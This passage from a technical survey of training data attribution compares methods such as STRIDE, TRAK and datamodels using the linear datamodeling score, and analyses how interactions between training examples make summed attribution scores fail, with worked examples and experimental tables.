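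2. Apply every operator to a target and record how much each one lowers the loss. Then fit a LASSO regression of these changes on the inclusion vectors.

The second stage fits an ordinary linear datamodel to data from simulated training runs. With about 1,000 subsets and 11.4 million training examples in the largest setting, the regression has far more unknowns than measurements. It can recover the right weights only if few examples matter, and the theory suggests that 1,000 subsets could be enough for about 50 influential examples. The typical pretraining solution had 53 to 56 nonzero weights, but the LASSO tends to produce sparse solutions anyway, so this doesn't show that only about 50 examples mattered.

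Dagli and colleagues measured the LDS on four language models, using 256 subsets of the pretraining data and 500 targets. LoGra uses compressed gradients, AirRep is a text encoder trained for attribution, GTE is a general-purpose text encoder, and TF-IDF only compares words.

| Method | 286M parameters | 537M | 897M | 1.38B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | 0.158 | 0.179 | 0.160 | 0.167 |
| AirRep | 0.141 | 0.159 | 0.144 | not feasible |
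| LoGra | 0.113 | 0.127 | 0.114 | 0.114 |
| GTE | 0.101 | 0.113 | 0.103 | 0.128 |
| TF-IDF | 0.084 | 0.095 | 0.086 | 0.089 |

STRIDE had the highest LDS at every model size. On the largest model it took 9.9 hours, while Dagli and colleagues estimated from partial runs that LoGra would take 52 hours and AirRep 116. But comparing words, without using the model, scored about half as high as STRIDE. The LDS also varied widely between targets. On the largest model, its standard deviation was 0.131, almost as large as its average.

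This pretraining comparison doesn't include TRAK. The closest substitute is DsDm, which Dagli and colleagues included in their experiments fine-tuning Qwen2.5-0.5B, a half-billion-parameter language model, on four datasets of instructions and conversations.

| Fine-tuning data | DsDm | LoGra | AirRep | STRIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 0.122 | 0.069 | 0.226 | 0.243 |
| Tulu | 0.143 | 0.102 | 0.151 | 0.161 |
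| FLAN | 0.197 | 0.133 | 0.211 | 0.193 |
| SafeRLHF | 0.259 | 0.248 | 0.461 | 0.400 |

DsDm beat the other gradient methods, including TracIn and LESS, on all four datasets. It also narrowly beat STRIDE on FLAN, but AirRep beat DsDm on all four. The SafeRLHF figures are the least reliable, because that test used only five subsets and the others used 100.

TRAK appears only in the paper's small tests on images and tabular data. On CIFAR-10, LoGra had the highest LDS, followed by TracIn and STRIDE. TRAK ranked below TracIn, although Park and colleagues had found it far ahead on the same dataset. The number of networks and the ridge term can change TRAK's LDS severalfold, so a ranking from one paper may not hold under another's settings.

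### What affects the LDS besides accuracy

Scores from different papers are hard to compare even when the dataset and network are the same. Park and colleagues removed half the data and averaged over seeds, whereas Ilyas and Engstrom removed as little as 1% and kept the seed fixed.

The amount of data removed matters because it determines how much the outputs vary across random subsets. If effects add up, this variance is proportional to α(1 − α), where α is the fraction of the data that remains. The product is 0.25 when half the data remains and 0.0099 when 99% remains, about 25 times less. The variance from seeds doesn't shrink similarly. If the median noise that Vary and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 applies to half-size subsets, then with 1% removed, seeds would cause about 87 times as much variance as the choice of data. Even a perfect predictor of the average output would then reach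 a correlation of only about 0.23 with five-run averages. MAGIC reached a correlation of 0.96, which was possible only because the seed was fixed.

Scores from one subset size can be useful at another. Park and colleagues computed TRAK scores for CIFAR-2 from networks trained on half the data, then tested them on subsets containing three quarters of it. Targets with a high LDS at one size generally had a high LDS at the other, although the predictions were somewhat less accurate.

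Because the LDS uses only ranks, it also misses errors of scale. MAGIC closely predicted the losses of the retrained models. The predictions from TRAK and EK-FAC were wrong by orders of magnitude, so Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale them to plot them on the same graph.

### Random subsets and chosen examples

Scores with a higher LDS aren't always more useful for choosing data. Dagli and colleagues used several methods to pick 1,000 of FLAN's 100,000 training examples for each of 66 tasks. They fine-tuned a new copy of the same model on each selection and measured how closely the words in its answers matched those in the correct answers.

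| Method | LDS on FLAN | Answer score after selection |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | not applicable | 42.97 |
| TF-IDF | 0.025 | 49.47 |
| LESS | 0.164 | 49.51 |
| STRIDE | 0.193 | 49.65 |
| AirRep | 0.211 | 49.66 |
| LoGra | 0.133 | 49.94 |

All five methods clearly beat random choice and scored within half a point of one another, although AirRep's LDS was about eight times that of TF-IDF. Picking 1,000 examples for a task may require little more than recognising similar questions, and comparing words already does that well.

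In a pretraining experiment, Dagli and colleagues also trained each model a little further on the 10, 20 or 50 examples with the highest STRIDE scores for a target, and compared the effect with that of random examples. The differences were tiny across the four model sizes, and 2 of the 12 had the wrong sign, even though STRIDE had the highest LDS on these models.

The LDS depends on all the training examples, while a chosen removal may depend on only a few. Suppose a training set has 10,000 examples whose effects add up exactly. Ten of them raise the output by 0.1 each. Of the rest, half raise it by 0.01 each and half lower it by 0.01 each. The ten strong examples account for only 9% of the output's variance across random subsets, because there are so many weak ones.

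A method that scores every weak example correctly but gives the ten strong ones zero would have a correlation of 0.95 with the true outputs. Removing those ten would lower the output by 1, about twice its standard deviation across random halves of the data, but the method would predict no change. A method that instead scores the ten correctly and gives all the others zero would have a correlation of only 0.30, but would predict this removal perfectly.

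TRAK's results on CIFAR-10 may partly resemble the second case, since its LDS was low but it was about as good as datamodels at finding images whose removal flips a prediction. Interactions can also cause a mismatch, as in the earlier case of a photograph with ten near-duplicates.

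## What goes wrong when the effects of separate examples are simply added?

Adding up attribution scores assumes that a training example has the same effect whatever else is in the training set. Two kinds of interaction break this assumption. Redundant examples can replace one another, so removing one changes little while another remains. Complementary examples help only together, so removing either one loses the whole benefit.

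### Two pairs worked by hand

Suppose only two training examples, A and B, affect whether a network classifies a target correctly, and the output is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. A and B are redundant if either one is enough for a correct classification, and complementary if the network needs both. A random training subset includes each of them with probability α.

A's datamodel weight is the average effect of adding A. In the complementary pair, adding A raises the output by 1 only when B is present, so A's weight is α. In the redundant pair, adding A raises the output by 1 only when B is absent, so its weight is 1 − α. B has the same weight as A in both cases.

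| Removed from the full set | True drop | Predicted at α = 0.9 | Predicted at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the redundant pair | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Both of the redundant pair | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| One of the complementary pair | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Both of the complementary pair | 1 | 1.8 | 1 |

At α = 0.9, most subsets contain the other example, so the weights are nearly right for single removals, but their sums are badly wrong for joint removals. The datamodel predicts a drop of 0.2 for the redundant pair and 1.8 for the complementary pair, although the output can't fall by more than 1.

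At α = 0.5, the linear surrogate correctly predicts the effect of removing both examples in either pair, but not the effect of removing just one. It also gives the two pairs identical weights, so you can't tell from the weights which pair is redundant.

The success at α = 0.5 is special to pairs. Suppose having both examples adds an extra c to the output. Removing both loses c once, but each example's weight contains αc, so the sum contains 2αc, which equals c only at α = 0.5. With three complementary examples, each weight is α², and the sum matches the true drop of 1 only at α ≈ 0.58. Three redundant examples require α ≈ 0.42 instead, so no single α is right for both cases.

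For the complementary pair at α = 0.9, the linear datamodel explains about 95% of the variance but overstates the effect of removing both examples by 80%.

The direction of the error depends on whether examples are removed from the training set or added to it. When two examples are redundant, removing either one from the full set has no effect, so the sum understates the effect of removing both. Adding either one to a set with neither raises the output by 1, so the sum is 2, which overstates the benefit of adding both. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, point out that ranking examples by score and taking the top ones ignores interactions and can count near-duplicates several times. They instead score a group by how much its removal increases uncertainty about the prediction.

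### A formula for any group

To get their formula for group effects, Saunshi and colleagues take a random subset S′ and remove every member of a group G that it contains. The average drop in the output is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(S')-f(S'\setminus G)\big]=\alpha\sum_{i\in G}w_i-\sum_{T\subseteq G,\ |T|\ge2}\Big(-\sqrt{\tfrac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}}\Big)^{|T|}c_T$$

where the $c_T$ are the Fourier coefficients of the output, one for each group of examples. The weights have a factor of α in front because each member is in S′ to begin with only with probability α.

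The second sum comes from the standardised entries. An absent example has the entry $-\sqrt{\alpha/(1-\alpha)}$. When all of G is absent, every term that involves only members of G becomes a constant, and every other term still averages to zero.

For the redundant pair at α = 0.9, the weights contribute 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. The pair's coefficient is −0.09 and its multiplier is 9, so the interaction contributes another 0.81. The total of 0.99 is correct because 99% of random subsets contain at least one of the two examples.

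The multiplier has size 1 for every group at α = 0.5. At α = 0.9 it triples with each extra member, reaching 59,049 for a group of ten. A coefficient too small to matter for the average fit can therefore determine the effect of removing a group.

Saunshi and colleagues also bound the whole interaction term by $\sqrt{B_{\ge2}}/(1-\alpha)^{|G|/2}$, where $B_{\ge2}$ is the mean squared error of the best linear datamodel. Since $(1-\alpha)^{|G|}$ is the probability that a random subset contains no member of the group, the bound is loosest for groups that random subsets rarely leave out entirely. For a group of ten examples, the bound is 32 times the datamodel's root mean squared error at α = 0.5 and 100,000 times at α = 0.9.

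Datamodels predicted the effect of removing hundreds of CIFAR-10 images far better than this bound guarantees. An upper bound only limits how large the error can be, so Saunshi and colleagues looked for a plausible function whose group effects actually grow exponentially.

### A threshold

Networks classify some unusual photographs correctly only after training on enough closely related images. Suppose a photograph has M related training images, and the output is 1 if more than half of them are in the training set and 0 otherwise. Adding or removing one of these images then changes the output only when exactly half of the others are present. This almost never happens when each subset contains nine tenths of the training data (α = 0.9), because a typical subset contains about nine tenths of the related images.

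The table shows the drop in output that a datamodel fitted at α = 0.9 predicts for the smallest removal from the full training set that changes the output. The true drop is 1 in every row.

| Related images | Images removed | Weight of each | Predicted drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 0.049 | 0.15 |
| 11 | 6 | 0.0015 | 0.009 |
| 21 | 11 | 0.0000064 | 0.00007 |

For α above 0.5, Saunshi and colleagues state that the average effect of removing g of the related images is at least

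$$\frac{1}{g}\Big(\frac{1}{2(1-\alpha)}\Big)^{g-1}$$

times the sum of their separate effects. At α = 0.9, the second factor grows fivefold with each extra image. The proof uses approximations that suit a small fraction of a large set, so the rate isn't exact for small ones. With three related images, all of them removed, and α = 0.9, the formula gives a ratio of at least 8.3, but direct calculation gives 0.972/0.54 = 1.8.

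Fitting at α = 0.5 removes the exponential gap but turns the underestimate into an overestimate. Random subsets now fall close to the threshold, so adding or removing a single image often changes the outcome. With 21 related images, each gets a weight of 0.18, and the predicted drop from removing 11 is 1.9, when the true drop is 1.

### How much does the margin help?

Group effects may add up better on margins than on probabilities. To show this, Saunshi and colleagues replace the sudden jump from 0 to 1 with a smooth curve, so that the probability of the correct class is

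$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s(r-1/2)}}$$

where r is the fraction of the related images in the training set and s sets the steepness. The log-odds are then

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=s\big(r-\tfrac12\big)$$

This is a linear function of the inclusion vector, so every group's effect on the log-odds is exactly the sum of its members' effects.

With ten related images and s = 20, the log-odds are 10 when all ten are present, and each removal lowers them by 2, so adding the separate effects on the log-odds gives exactly the right total. The probability falls much less evenly. Removing one image lowers it only from 0.99995 to 0.9997, so adding the separate effects of five removals predicts a drop of about 0.0015. Removing all five together actually lowers it to 0.5, a drop of about 0.5.

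This is a good reason to prefer margins to probabilities, but the exponential gap and the additivity result concern different functions. The gap is proved for a sudden jump, where p is exactly 0 or 1 and the log-odds are infinite, while additivity needs a finite s. Additivity also requires p to follow a logistic curve exactly, and nothing guarantees that a real network's probability does so as related images disappear.

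Changing the scale of the output cannot make the effects of a fully redundant pair additive. If A alone, B alone and the two together all give the same output, an additive formula must give each example a weight of zero. The formula then predicts the same output with neither example, which is wrong. An additive formula failed in this way on the earlier case of ten near-duplicates, even though the output was a margin.

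### Early work on group effects

Before datamodels existed, Koh, Ang and colleagues tested summed influence function scores in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019). They used logistic regression models for five datasets and built 1,700 groups per dataset, each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training data. They tried to make the approximation fail by grouping examples that shared features, belonged to one class or strongly influenced the same target.

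The predicted effects still ranked the groups well, with a Spearman correlation of 0.89 to 0.99 against the effects measured by retraining. But the predictions were usually too small, sometimes by a lot. Koh and colleagues proved that this underestimation occurs when the group consists of copies of one example, and they built counterexamples showing that neither the good ranking nor the underestimation holds in general.

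In *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, Basu, You and Feizi (2019) added the next term of the expansion, which depends on how the examples in a group act together. This term is negligible for a single example, where it shrinks like 1/n², but for a group it grows with the square of the fraction removed. When they removed half the training data from a logistic regression on handwritten digits, the extra term improved the correlation with retraining by more than 55%. For deep networks, the estimates across different groups were not good with or without the term.

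### Amplification

Linear regression has a formula for the effect of removing any group of examples, so we can see exactly where the sum goes wrong. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses this formula to separate two kinds of failure. In amplification, a group's effect is much larger than the sum of its members' effects. In cancellation, removing a whole group has less effect than removing part of it.

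Amplification is easiest to see with identical examples. If the training set contains c copies of an example, each with leverage h (its share of the curvature in its own direction), then

$$\frac{\text{effect of removing all } c \text{ copies}}{\text{effect of removing one copy}}=\frac{c(1-h)}{1-ch}$$

If the effects simply added, this ratio would be c. The true ratio is always larger for two or more copies, and it grows without limit as ch approaches 1. For two copies, each with leverage 0.4, the ratio is 2 × 0.6/0.2 = 6, so removing both has three times the effect that the sum predicts.

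A line through the origin, fitted by least squares to two copies of the point (2, 4) and two copies of the point (1, 1), has a slope of 1.8. Removing one copy of (2, 4) lowers the slope by 0.13, because the other copy still keeps it high. Removing both leaves only the points at (1, 1), so the slope falls to 1. That is a drop of 0.8, whereas adding the two separate effects predicts a drop of only 0.27.

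Influence functions do worse than the sum of exact effects. They give each copy 0.08 and so predict 0.16 for the pair. Hu and colleagues show that the exact effect is an infinite series, of which the influence function keeps only the first term. In this case the series is

$$0.8=0.16\times(1+0.8+0.8^2+0.8^3+\cdots)$$

Keeping the second term as well raises the prediction to 0.29. This is still little more than a third of the true effect, because the terms shrink slowly when the copies dominate the fit.

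### Cancellation, and why the top scores can mislead

Suppose we fit an ordinary line, with an intercept, to the points (−2, −10), (−1, 0), (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, −10), and use it to predict the value at x = 0.5. We want to raise this prediction as much as possible by removing at most two points.

| Points removed | Prediction at 0.5 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | −4.0 | 0 |
| (−2, −10) | −2.5 | +1.5 |
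| (2, −10) | 0.5 | +4.5 |
| (−2, −10) and (2, −10) | 0.0 | +4.0 |
| (1, 0) | −5.4 | −1.4 |
| (2, −10) and (1, 0) | 4.2 | +8.2 |

The two low points are the only ones that raise the prediction when removed separately, so any rule that picks the points with the top scores will choose these two. Their separate effects add up to 6, but removing both raises the prediction by 4, less than removing (2, −10) alone does.

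The best choice is to remove (2, −10) and (1, 0) together, although removing (1, 0) on its own lowers the prediction. Once (2, −10) is removed, the line rises from the low point on the left, and (1, 0) keeps it from rising more steeply. The effect of removing (1, 0) therefore changes sign when (2, −10) is also removed, and no fixed score for (1, 0) can represent that change. Exact leave-one-out effects would fail here just as badly as approximate ones.

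An adaptive search can do better by removing the most influential example, refitting the model, recomputing all the scores and repeating. In this case it first removes (2, −10) and then (1, 0), which has become the best remaining choice. Hu and colleagues prove that the adaptive search finds the best pair in a family of cancellation problems if the example with the largest separate effect belongs to that pair.

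Amplification can also make this search fail. If two copies of an example matter only when both are removed, each copy may never have the highest score, so the search picks another example first and can't undo that mistake. Checking every possible group would avoid this, but the number of groups grows too quickly for that to be practical.

Hu and colleagues compared adaptive search with fixed scores on a linear regression for concrete strength, a logistic regression on waveform data and a small network trained on 5,000 handwritten digits. The adaptive search found groups with more influence on average in all three tasks and at every group size tested. Fixed scores did worse even in the classification tasks, where the output was the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). Some of the gain may come from updating the influence estimates after each refit rather than from accounting for interactions.

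The adaptive search takes a lot of computing time. For the digits, choosing up to 50 images for each of 50 targets took about 28 hours on one GPU, even though the search removed five images at a time and continued training from the previous networks.

These failures also matter when researchers compare attribution methods. The linear datamodeling score tests sums of attribution scores, so a method could describe interactions between examples correctly and get no credit for it. Hu and colleagues therefore ask whether a higher value reflects better attribution or a closer match to the additive assumption.

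### A term for each pair

*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* adds a correction for every pair of examples in a group. Its target f is a quantity to minimise, such as the loss on held-out data. Let $u_i=H^{-1}\nabla L(z_i)$, which is n times the estimated shift in the parameters when training example i is removed. The change in f after removing a group G is then approximately

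$$f(S\setminus G)-f(S)\approx\frac1n\sum_{i\in G}\nabla f^\top u_i+\frac{1}{2n^2}\sum_{i\in G}\sum_{j\in G}u_i^\top H_f\,u_j$$

where $H_f$ contains the second derivatives of the target with respect to the parameters. The first part is the usual sum of influences, with the sign for removal. The second part describes how the examples' shifts combine on a curved target.

Suppose the model has one parameter, and the target loss has slope 1 and curvature 2 at its current value. Removing either of two similar examples moves the parameter by 0.1 and raises the loss by 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.11. Removing both moves it by 0.2 and raises the loss by 0.2 + 0.04 = 0.24, which is 0.02 more than the sum of the separate changes. If the separate removals instead moved the parameter by 0.1 in opposite directions, removing both would leave the loss unchanged, but the separate changes of 0.11 and −0.09 would add up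 to 0.02.

For logistic regression, the pair term is positive when two examples have similar features and the same label. Such examples are redundant, so adding both lowers the loss by less than the sum of their separate benefits. The term is negative when the features are similar but the labels differ. These examples are complementary because together they indicate where the boundary between the classes lies.

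The correction accounts only for interactions that arise in the step from parameters to target. It still adds up the parameter shifts. If the target is a linear function of the parameters, $H_f$ is zero and the pair term vanishes. In the regression with two copies of (2, 4), the target is the slope itself, so the corrected formula would still predict 0.16 instead of 0.8. The correction would also add nothing to TRAK's linearised log-odds.

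Basu and colleagues instead correct the estimated parameter shift, which is the source of the error in that regression. For neural networks, though, retrained parameters may not change smoothly as an example's weight changes, and a second-order expansion can then be less accurate than a first-order one.

### Tests on groups of similar examples

The interaction-aware method went through tests on six combinations of dataset and model:

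- logistic regression and a small network on MNIST digits
- a small network on pictures of clothing
- small networks on two regression tasks, the strength of concrete and the severity of Parkinson's disease
- a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10

Each test used 50 groups of training examples. Each group contained 400 examples (100 for the small concrete dataset): one chosen at random and those for which the model gave the most similar outputs. The researchers retrained the model without each group and compared the actual change in average test loss with the predicted change.

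The rank correlation for summed influences ranged from strong on MNIST to nearly zero on the harder tasks. Adding the pair term gave the highest correlation in all six tests, up to 0.67 above the plain sum. TRAK and TracIn scores, summed over each group, did about as well as ordinary influence functions. Adding the correction from Basu and colleagues gave unstable results, and combining it with the pair term either changed little or made the predictions much worse.

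The tests that produced these near-zero correlations differ in important ways from those of Koh and colleagues, who found correlations of 0.89 to 0.99 using logistic regression and groups of very different sizes. Here most of the models are neural networks, and all the groups for a dataset are the same size, so a method can't rank them well just by predicting larger effects for larger groups.

### Choosing data by summed scores

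Redundancy causes the clearest practical problems when people use attribution scores to select training data. In one experiment in the same paper, the researchers used small networks to score a pool of 5,000 images of digits or clothing, then trained new networks from scratch on selections of different sizes.

Training on the images with the best separate scores gave a higher test loss than training on randomly chosen images. When few images were selected, the top-scoring ones came from only a few classes, so the network couldn't learn the others. The pair term corrected this without an explicit rule about classes. A greedy search added one image at a time, using the pair term to penalise candidates whose effects overlapped with those of images already chosen. Its selections were about as varied as random ones and gave the lowest test loss on both datasets.

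The scores describe small changes to a model trained on the whole pool, but a selection of 500 images leaves out nine tenths of that pool. Besides redundancy, some of the failure may therefore come from using the scores for a much larger change than they describe.

A larger experiment selected data for fine-tuning the language model Llama-3.1-8B. For each of seven tasks, each method chose 13,534 examples, or 5%, from a pool of about 270,000 instructions with answers. The table gives test scores averaged over five seeds.

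| Task | Random choice | Summed influence | With the pair term |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (arithmetic problems) | 46.8 | 19.4 | 52.7 |
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 24.7 | 20.6 | 30.9 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 90.0 | 88.7 | 90.4 |
| HellaSwag (plausible endings) | 56.5 | 48.7 | 63.4 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 77.5 | 77.4 | 79.4 |
| ECQA (common sense) | 69.9 | 69.5 | 71.2 |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 75.8 | 76.9 | 79.9 |
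| Average | 63.0 | 57.3 | 66.9 |

Summed influence did worse than random choice on six of the seven tasks, though the gaps on PIQA and ECQA are within the variation between seeds. Adding the pair term did better than random choice on all seven. Both methods used the same gradients and the same starting model, so the comparison isolates the pair term well. The pair term also added very little compute, since the greedy search took about 50 seconds per task, compared with roughly 31 GPU-hours for everything else.

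The experiment also included LESS, a gradient-similarity method, and two methods that choose text resembling the target task. All three had lower average scores than random choice. But on GSM8K, both text-similarity methods scored about 58 and beat the pair term. GSM8K problems are all short and alike, so training on near-copies of them may work well. None of the three methods penalised overlap between the chosen examples, so it is still unclear whether a simpler rule for variety would work as well as the pair term.

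Summed scores don't always select badly, as DsDm's results and the selection experiment on FLAN showed. Those experiments used different pools, models and targets from the Llama experiment, so it is hard to say which difference mattered. Summing is obviously risky when a pool contains many near-copies of the top-scoring example, because the tenth copy counts as much as the first.

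## Can a surrogate with interaction terms do better, and at what cost?

Surrogates that include interactions often predict the behavior of retrained models better than linear ones do, but most of the evidence comes from experiments on a few dozen groups of training data. Single examples have too many possible interactions to estimate each one separately. The 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 form about 1.25 billion pairs and 21 trillion triples. Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 networks on random halves of this dataset, but a surrogate with a weight for each pair would have over 4,000 times as many weights to estimate. Researchers therefore study groups of examples, assume that interactions follow a simple pattern, or do both.

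### A term for each pair

A quadratic surrogate adds a weight for every pair to the linear formula:

$$g(S') = b + \sum_{i\in S'} w_i + \sum_{\{i,j\}\subseteq S'} w_{ij}$$

Here i and j can be single examples or groups. The weight $w_{ij}$ is added only when both are present, so it is positive for a complementary pair and negative for a redundant one. For the earlier redundant pair, in which either member is enough to raise the output from 0 to 1, a weight of 1 for each member and −1 for the pair give the exact output. With a third interchangeable member, the same weights give 3 − 3 = 0 instead of 1 when all three are present, so an exact formula also needs a weight of 1 for the triple.

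Adding interaction terms quickly increases the number of weights. For 24 groups, a linear surrogate has 25 weights, a quadratic one has 301, and a cubic one, which includes triples, has 2,325. A surrogate with every possible interaction has about 16.8 million.

### Comparing whole subsets

Zhang and colleagues avoid listing interactions by comparing whole subsets. Their kernel surrogate measures the similarity of two subsets as

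$$\kappa(S,S') = e^{-\gamma\, d(S,S')}$$

where d(S, S′) is the number of groups that are in one subset but not the other. If $S_1,\dots,S_m$ are subsets with known outputs, the prediction for a new subset is

$$g(S')=\sum_{j=1}^{m}\theta_j\,\kappa(S_j,S'),\qquad \theta=(K+\lambda I)^{-1}f$$

where K is the table of similarities between the known subsets, f is the list of their outputs and λ is a ridge term. The fit has one unknown per known subset, however many interactions are possible. By default, γ is one divided by the number of groups. With 50 groups, two subsets that differ in five groups have a similarity of 0.90, and two that differ in 25 have a similarity of 0.61.

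The kernel covers interactions of every order because it is a product with one factor per group, which is 1 if the group has the same status in both subsets and $e^{-\gamma}$ if it doesn't. With few known subsets, the predictions depend heavily on the assumptions built into this product. For 50 groups and α = 0.5, it implies that the squared Fourier coefficient of a pair is typically about 1% of that of a single group. Together, the 1,225 pairs can still account for about a quarter as much variance as the single groups. But the kernel treats all pairs alike, so it is poorly suited to a task in which a few pairs interact strongly and the rest not at all.

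Zhang and colleagues also avoid retraining a network for every subset. They linearise one trained network using projected gradients, as TRAK does, and compute the gradients only once. They then refit the linearised model on each subset, which takes only a small logistic regression, and record its loss on the target data. Because of the refitting, these losses can reflect interactions between examples that affect the same parameters, but not changes in the features that a network would learn from different data.

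The linear approximation had an average error of 1.0% of the network's output on CIFAR-10 and 2.4% on modular arithmetic. Removing a group may change the output by only a few per cent, so even a 1% error can be large relative to the group's effect.

The next table compares the kernel surrogate with simpler ones. Its units are 50 random groups of 1,000 images for CIFAR-10, 25 groups of equations for modular arithmetic, 50 single examples for a language model's prompt, and ten robot tasks. The errors are on a different scale in each row.

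| Residual error | Linear surrogate | Degree-1 kernel | Degree-2 kernel | Degree-3 kernel | Distance kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4.4 | 3.8 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| Modular arithmetic | 4.6 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 3.3 | 1.5 |
| Prompt examples | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Robot tasks | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The distance kernel had the lowest or joint-lowest error in every row, but not all of its advantage comes from interactions. A degree-1 kernel, which is also linear in the inclusion vector, achieved more than three quarters of the improvement on modular arithmetic. That part must come from fitting the same linear form better, for example with stronger regularisation. On CIFAR-10, most of the improvement required interactions.

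Zhang and colleagues also measured the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs. The kernel surrogate scored higher than the linear one on all five tasks, with 0.30 against 0.18 for addition modulo 97, 0.52 against 0.44 for a quadratic formula, and 0.80 against 0.76 for the robot tasks. The arithmetic comparisons are noisy. Each used only 50 subsets, 40 of them to fit the surrogate, and the score for addition had a standard deviation of 0.12 between runs.

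### Examples with several parts

Some training examples combine several kinds of data, called modalities. A record of a road segment might contain a satellite photograph and a table of traffic counts, and the photograph may be redundant if the table contains the same information. *Structured Kernel Surrogate Models for Multimodal Attribution* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the kernel surrogate to such data and attributes the test loss to each modality of each example.

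Their kernel multiplies two kinds of similarity. The first depends on how many examples are in only one of the two selections. The second applies only to examples in both selections, and it falls when an example has different modalities in each. Removing a whole record therefore counts differently from removing only its photograph. The attribution score for a photograph is the predicted test loss without it minus the predicted loss with it, holding the rest of the selection fixed. Unlike in a linear surrogate, this score can change when the rest of the selection changes.

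The rank correlation with actual losses was on average 57.8% higher than that of the best existing method, across traffic accident prediction in six US states and six standard multimodal tasks. This gain is relative, so the absolute improvement could be small where the best existing method had a low correlation.

### Sums of products

Heidari and colleagues use a different assumption, that a few products can describe all the interactions. With d groups and $x_j$ as the j-th entry of the inclusion vector, their surrogate is

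$$g(S')=\sum_{r=1}^{R}\prod_{j=1}^{d}\big(a_{rj}+b_{rj}x_j\big)$$

They call this a tensor network datamodel, because the outputs for all subsets form a tensor, a table with one dimension per group. The number of products, R, is the rank. Each product needs only 2d numbers, but multiplying it out can produce interactions among any number of groups.

An interaction can therefore involve many groups and still have low rank. If three groups help only together, the output is $x_1x_2x_3$, a single product. Redundancy can be just as compact. In the earlier case of a photograph with ten near-duplicates, their contribution to the margin was 5 if any were present and −5 if none were. That contribution is

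$$5-10\,(1-x_1)(1-x_2)\cdots(1-x_{10})$$

Multiplying this expression out gives a constant and 1,023 other terms, including one that involves all ten images. The expression has rank two as a sum of products.

Additive effects are awkward to write in this form, because the exact sum of 24 separate effects takes 24 products. A second version, the tensor train, handles them better. It gives each group two small matrices, one for when the group is present and one for when it is absent, and multiplies the matrices that apply in a fixed order. The size of the matrices limits how many numbers the calculation can carry from one group to the next. A linear datamodel needs only two, a running total and a constant. Two are also enough when a task needs at least one group from each of several sets of interchangeable groups, provided that the members of each set are adjacent in the order.

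In both versions, replacing every $x_j$ with α gives the average output over random subsets that include each group with probability α. A single fit can therefore estimate a group's average effect at any α, including α = 1, where it is the leave-one-out effect on the full training set. A linear datamodel gives each group one fixed weight, whatever α is. Heidari and colleagues tested this by refitting a small text classifier on every subset of ten groups, three of which had wrong labels. The error in the leave-one-out effects was 0.310 for a linear surrogate, 0.077 for a tensor train, which assumes low rank, and 0.009 for a distance kernel, which makes a simpler assumption.

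### A task with built-in interactions

The largest gains come on Heidari and colleagues' three-addition task, which a linear datamodel fitted badly. In this task, a transformer does three additions in a row modulo 31, as in 2 → 6 → 13 → 16. Each addition has a symbol, and the transformer must learn from its training data how much that symbol adds. It can always learn one of the three symbols from background data. It can learn each of the other two from any of three interchangeable groups of training data.

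Each random subset contains about half of the 24 groups. For each subset, Heidari and colleagues trained a transformer from scratch and recorded the log probability of the correct final answer, averaged over 31 starting numbers. They repeated this for ten chains of additions and tested the surrogates on 256 new subsets. In the table, an error of 0 is perfect, and an error of 1 is no better than always predicting the average. The number of retrainings includes those used to choose settings.

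| Surrogate | 256 retrainings | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.749 | 0.687 | 0.669 |
| Quadratic | 0.626 | 0.467 | 0.348 |
| Cubic | 0.669 | 0.510 | 0.342 |
| Sparse cubic | 0.859 | 0.635 | 0.271 |
| Distance kernel | 0.562 | 0.386 | 0.257 |
| Sum of products | 0.490 | 0.148 | 0.087 |
| Tensor train | 0.472 | 0.188 | 0.071 |

An idealised version of the task explains much of this. Suppose the transformer succeeds exactly when the subset contains at least one of groups 1 to 3 and at least one of groups 4 to 6. The output is then

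$$\big[1-(1-x_1)(1-x_2)(1-x_3)\big]\big[1-(1-x_4)(1-x_5)(1-x_6)\big]$$

At α = 0.5, the best linear surrogate leaves 60% of the variance unexplained, the best quadratic one 19% and the best cubic one 3%. So interactions among four or more groups hardly matter for predictions on random subsets. The cubic surrogate fitted to 1,024 retrainings left much more than 3% unexplained, because that was too few retrainings to estimate its 2,325 weights. The same formula can be written as a sum of four products, using 192 numbers for 24 groups. The main advantage of the tensor methods is that they need fewer retrainings to find the interactions.

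Heidari and colleagues tried the tensor train with the groups in a shuffled order and in an order that placed groups teaching the same addition together. The second order gave the tensor train an advantage, but it can't explain most of the gain, because the sum of products doesn't depend on the order and did almost as well. The choice of tensor network still matters a lot, since one that combines groups in a tree had an error of 0.766, worse than the linear surrogate.

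Training noise was also low because all the transformers in a run started from the same initial parameters. If the seeds had differed, as they did for the CIFAR-10 datamodels, every surrogate would have needed more retrainings.

Predicting the effect of chosen removals was harder than predicting random subsets. Heidari and colleagues removed all three groups that taught one addition from the full training set and compared the predicted and actual changes in log probability. With 1,024 retrainings, the typical error was 2.74 for the linear surrogate, 2.10 for the kernel and 1.40 for the tensor train. It was 6.29 for the sparse cubic surrogate, which had predicted random subsets almost as well as the kernel. These removals leave 21 of the 24 groups, while the surrogates were fitted mostly to subsets of about 12. With only 256 retrainings, even the tensor train was slightly less accurate than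 the linear surrogate.

### How strong are interactions in ordinary training?

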